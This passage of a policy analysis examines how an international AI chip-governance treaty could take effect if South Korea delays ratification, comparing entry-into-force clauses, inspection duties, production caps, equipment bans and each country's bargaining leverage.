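Suppose that everyone except South Korea has ratified, with Taiwan bound through a protocol. South Korea has signed, but its National Assembly is holding out for compensation for lost memory chip sales. Any separate supplier treaty also lacks only South Korea's ratification. The table shows who would be bound to what.

| | Supplier treaty first | Conditional duties | Waiver |
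|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | No treaty duties yet | Register chip clusters, admit inspectors and respect the training ceiling, but no production caps | Every duty, if both waive |
| Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan | No treaty duties yet | Let inspectors count chips and machines, and restrict sales to non-parties, but no production caps | Every duty for those that waive, none for the others |
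| South Korea | None | None | None |
| If South Korea then ratifies | Both treaties start | South Korea is bound and the caps begin | South Korea is bound, and so is anyone that had not waived |

The table leaves out the interim duty not to defeat the purpose of a signed treaty.

Requiring the supplier treaty to take effect first would only move South Korea's veto from the main agreement to that treaty. Drafters could let the supplier treaty take effect once any three of the four suppliers have joined, but then the main agreement might take effect without Taiwan.

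Conditional duties work well only if drafters postpone the right ones. Production caps should wait until South Korea ratifies, because capping the memory that Micron makes in Japan and Taiwan before then would shift sales to Samsung and SK hynix. The training ceiling should start at once, because otherwise South Korea's parliament could decide whether the United States and China had to stop their largest training runs.

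A waiver would also start the caps, so Japan might refuse one if it feared losing business to Korean companies. The United States and China could still start the agreement with Taiwan and the Netherlands, but it would not cover memory chips made in Japan or Korea.

South Korea's absence would be a problem under either approach. Samsung can make processor dies and high-bandwidth memory there and package them together, so a finished AI accelerator might never pass through a factory in a member state. Inspectors in Taiwan could count Korean memory that arrived there for packaging, but not memory sent to Malaysia, unless Malaysia joined. American export rules could keep some Korean memory from other non-parties in the meantime.

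As a non-party, South Korea would also face the members' default ban on chipmaking equipment. ASML would have to stop selling machines to Samsung and SK hynix, and perhaps stop servicing the ones they have. This would put heavy pressure on the National Assembly to ratify, but South Korea could retaliate by withholding HBM. A memory shortage would hurt members less if they had already agreed to limit AI chip production, though they would still need some memory for replacement processors. A temporary exemption would be safer. Members could keep supplying the Korean factories for perhaps twelve months if South Korea let inspectors count its HBM exports, much as the Montreal Protocol exempted non-parties that complied with its limits.

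The choice of clause also affects how much South Korea can demand. As a hypothetical example, suppose the agreement is worth $100 billion a year to the other participants if South Korea joins and $70 billion if they start without it. If nothing can start without South Korea, it could ask for nearly $100 billion. If the others can waive its ratification, they should pay no more than $30 billion, the value its membership adds. An agreement without Taiwan, by contrast, would cover hardly any advanced logic chips and might be worth almost nothing to the others, so the power to start without Taiwan would do little to reduce what it could demand.
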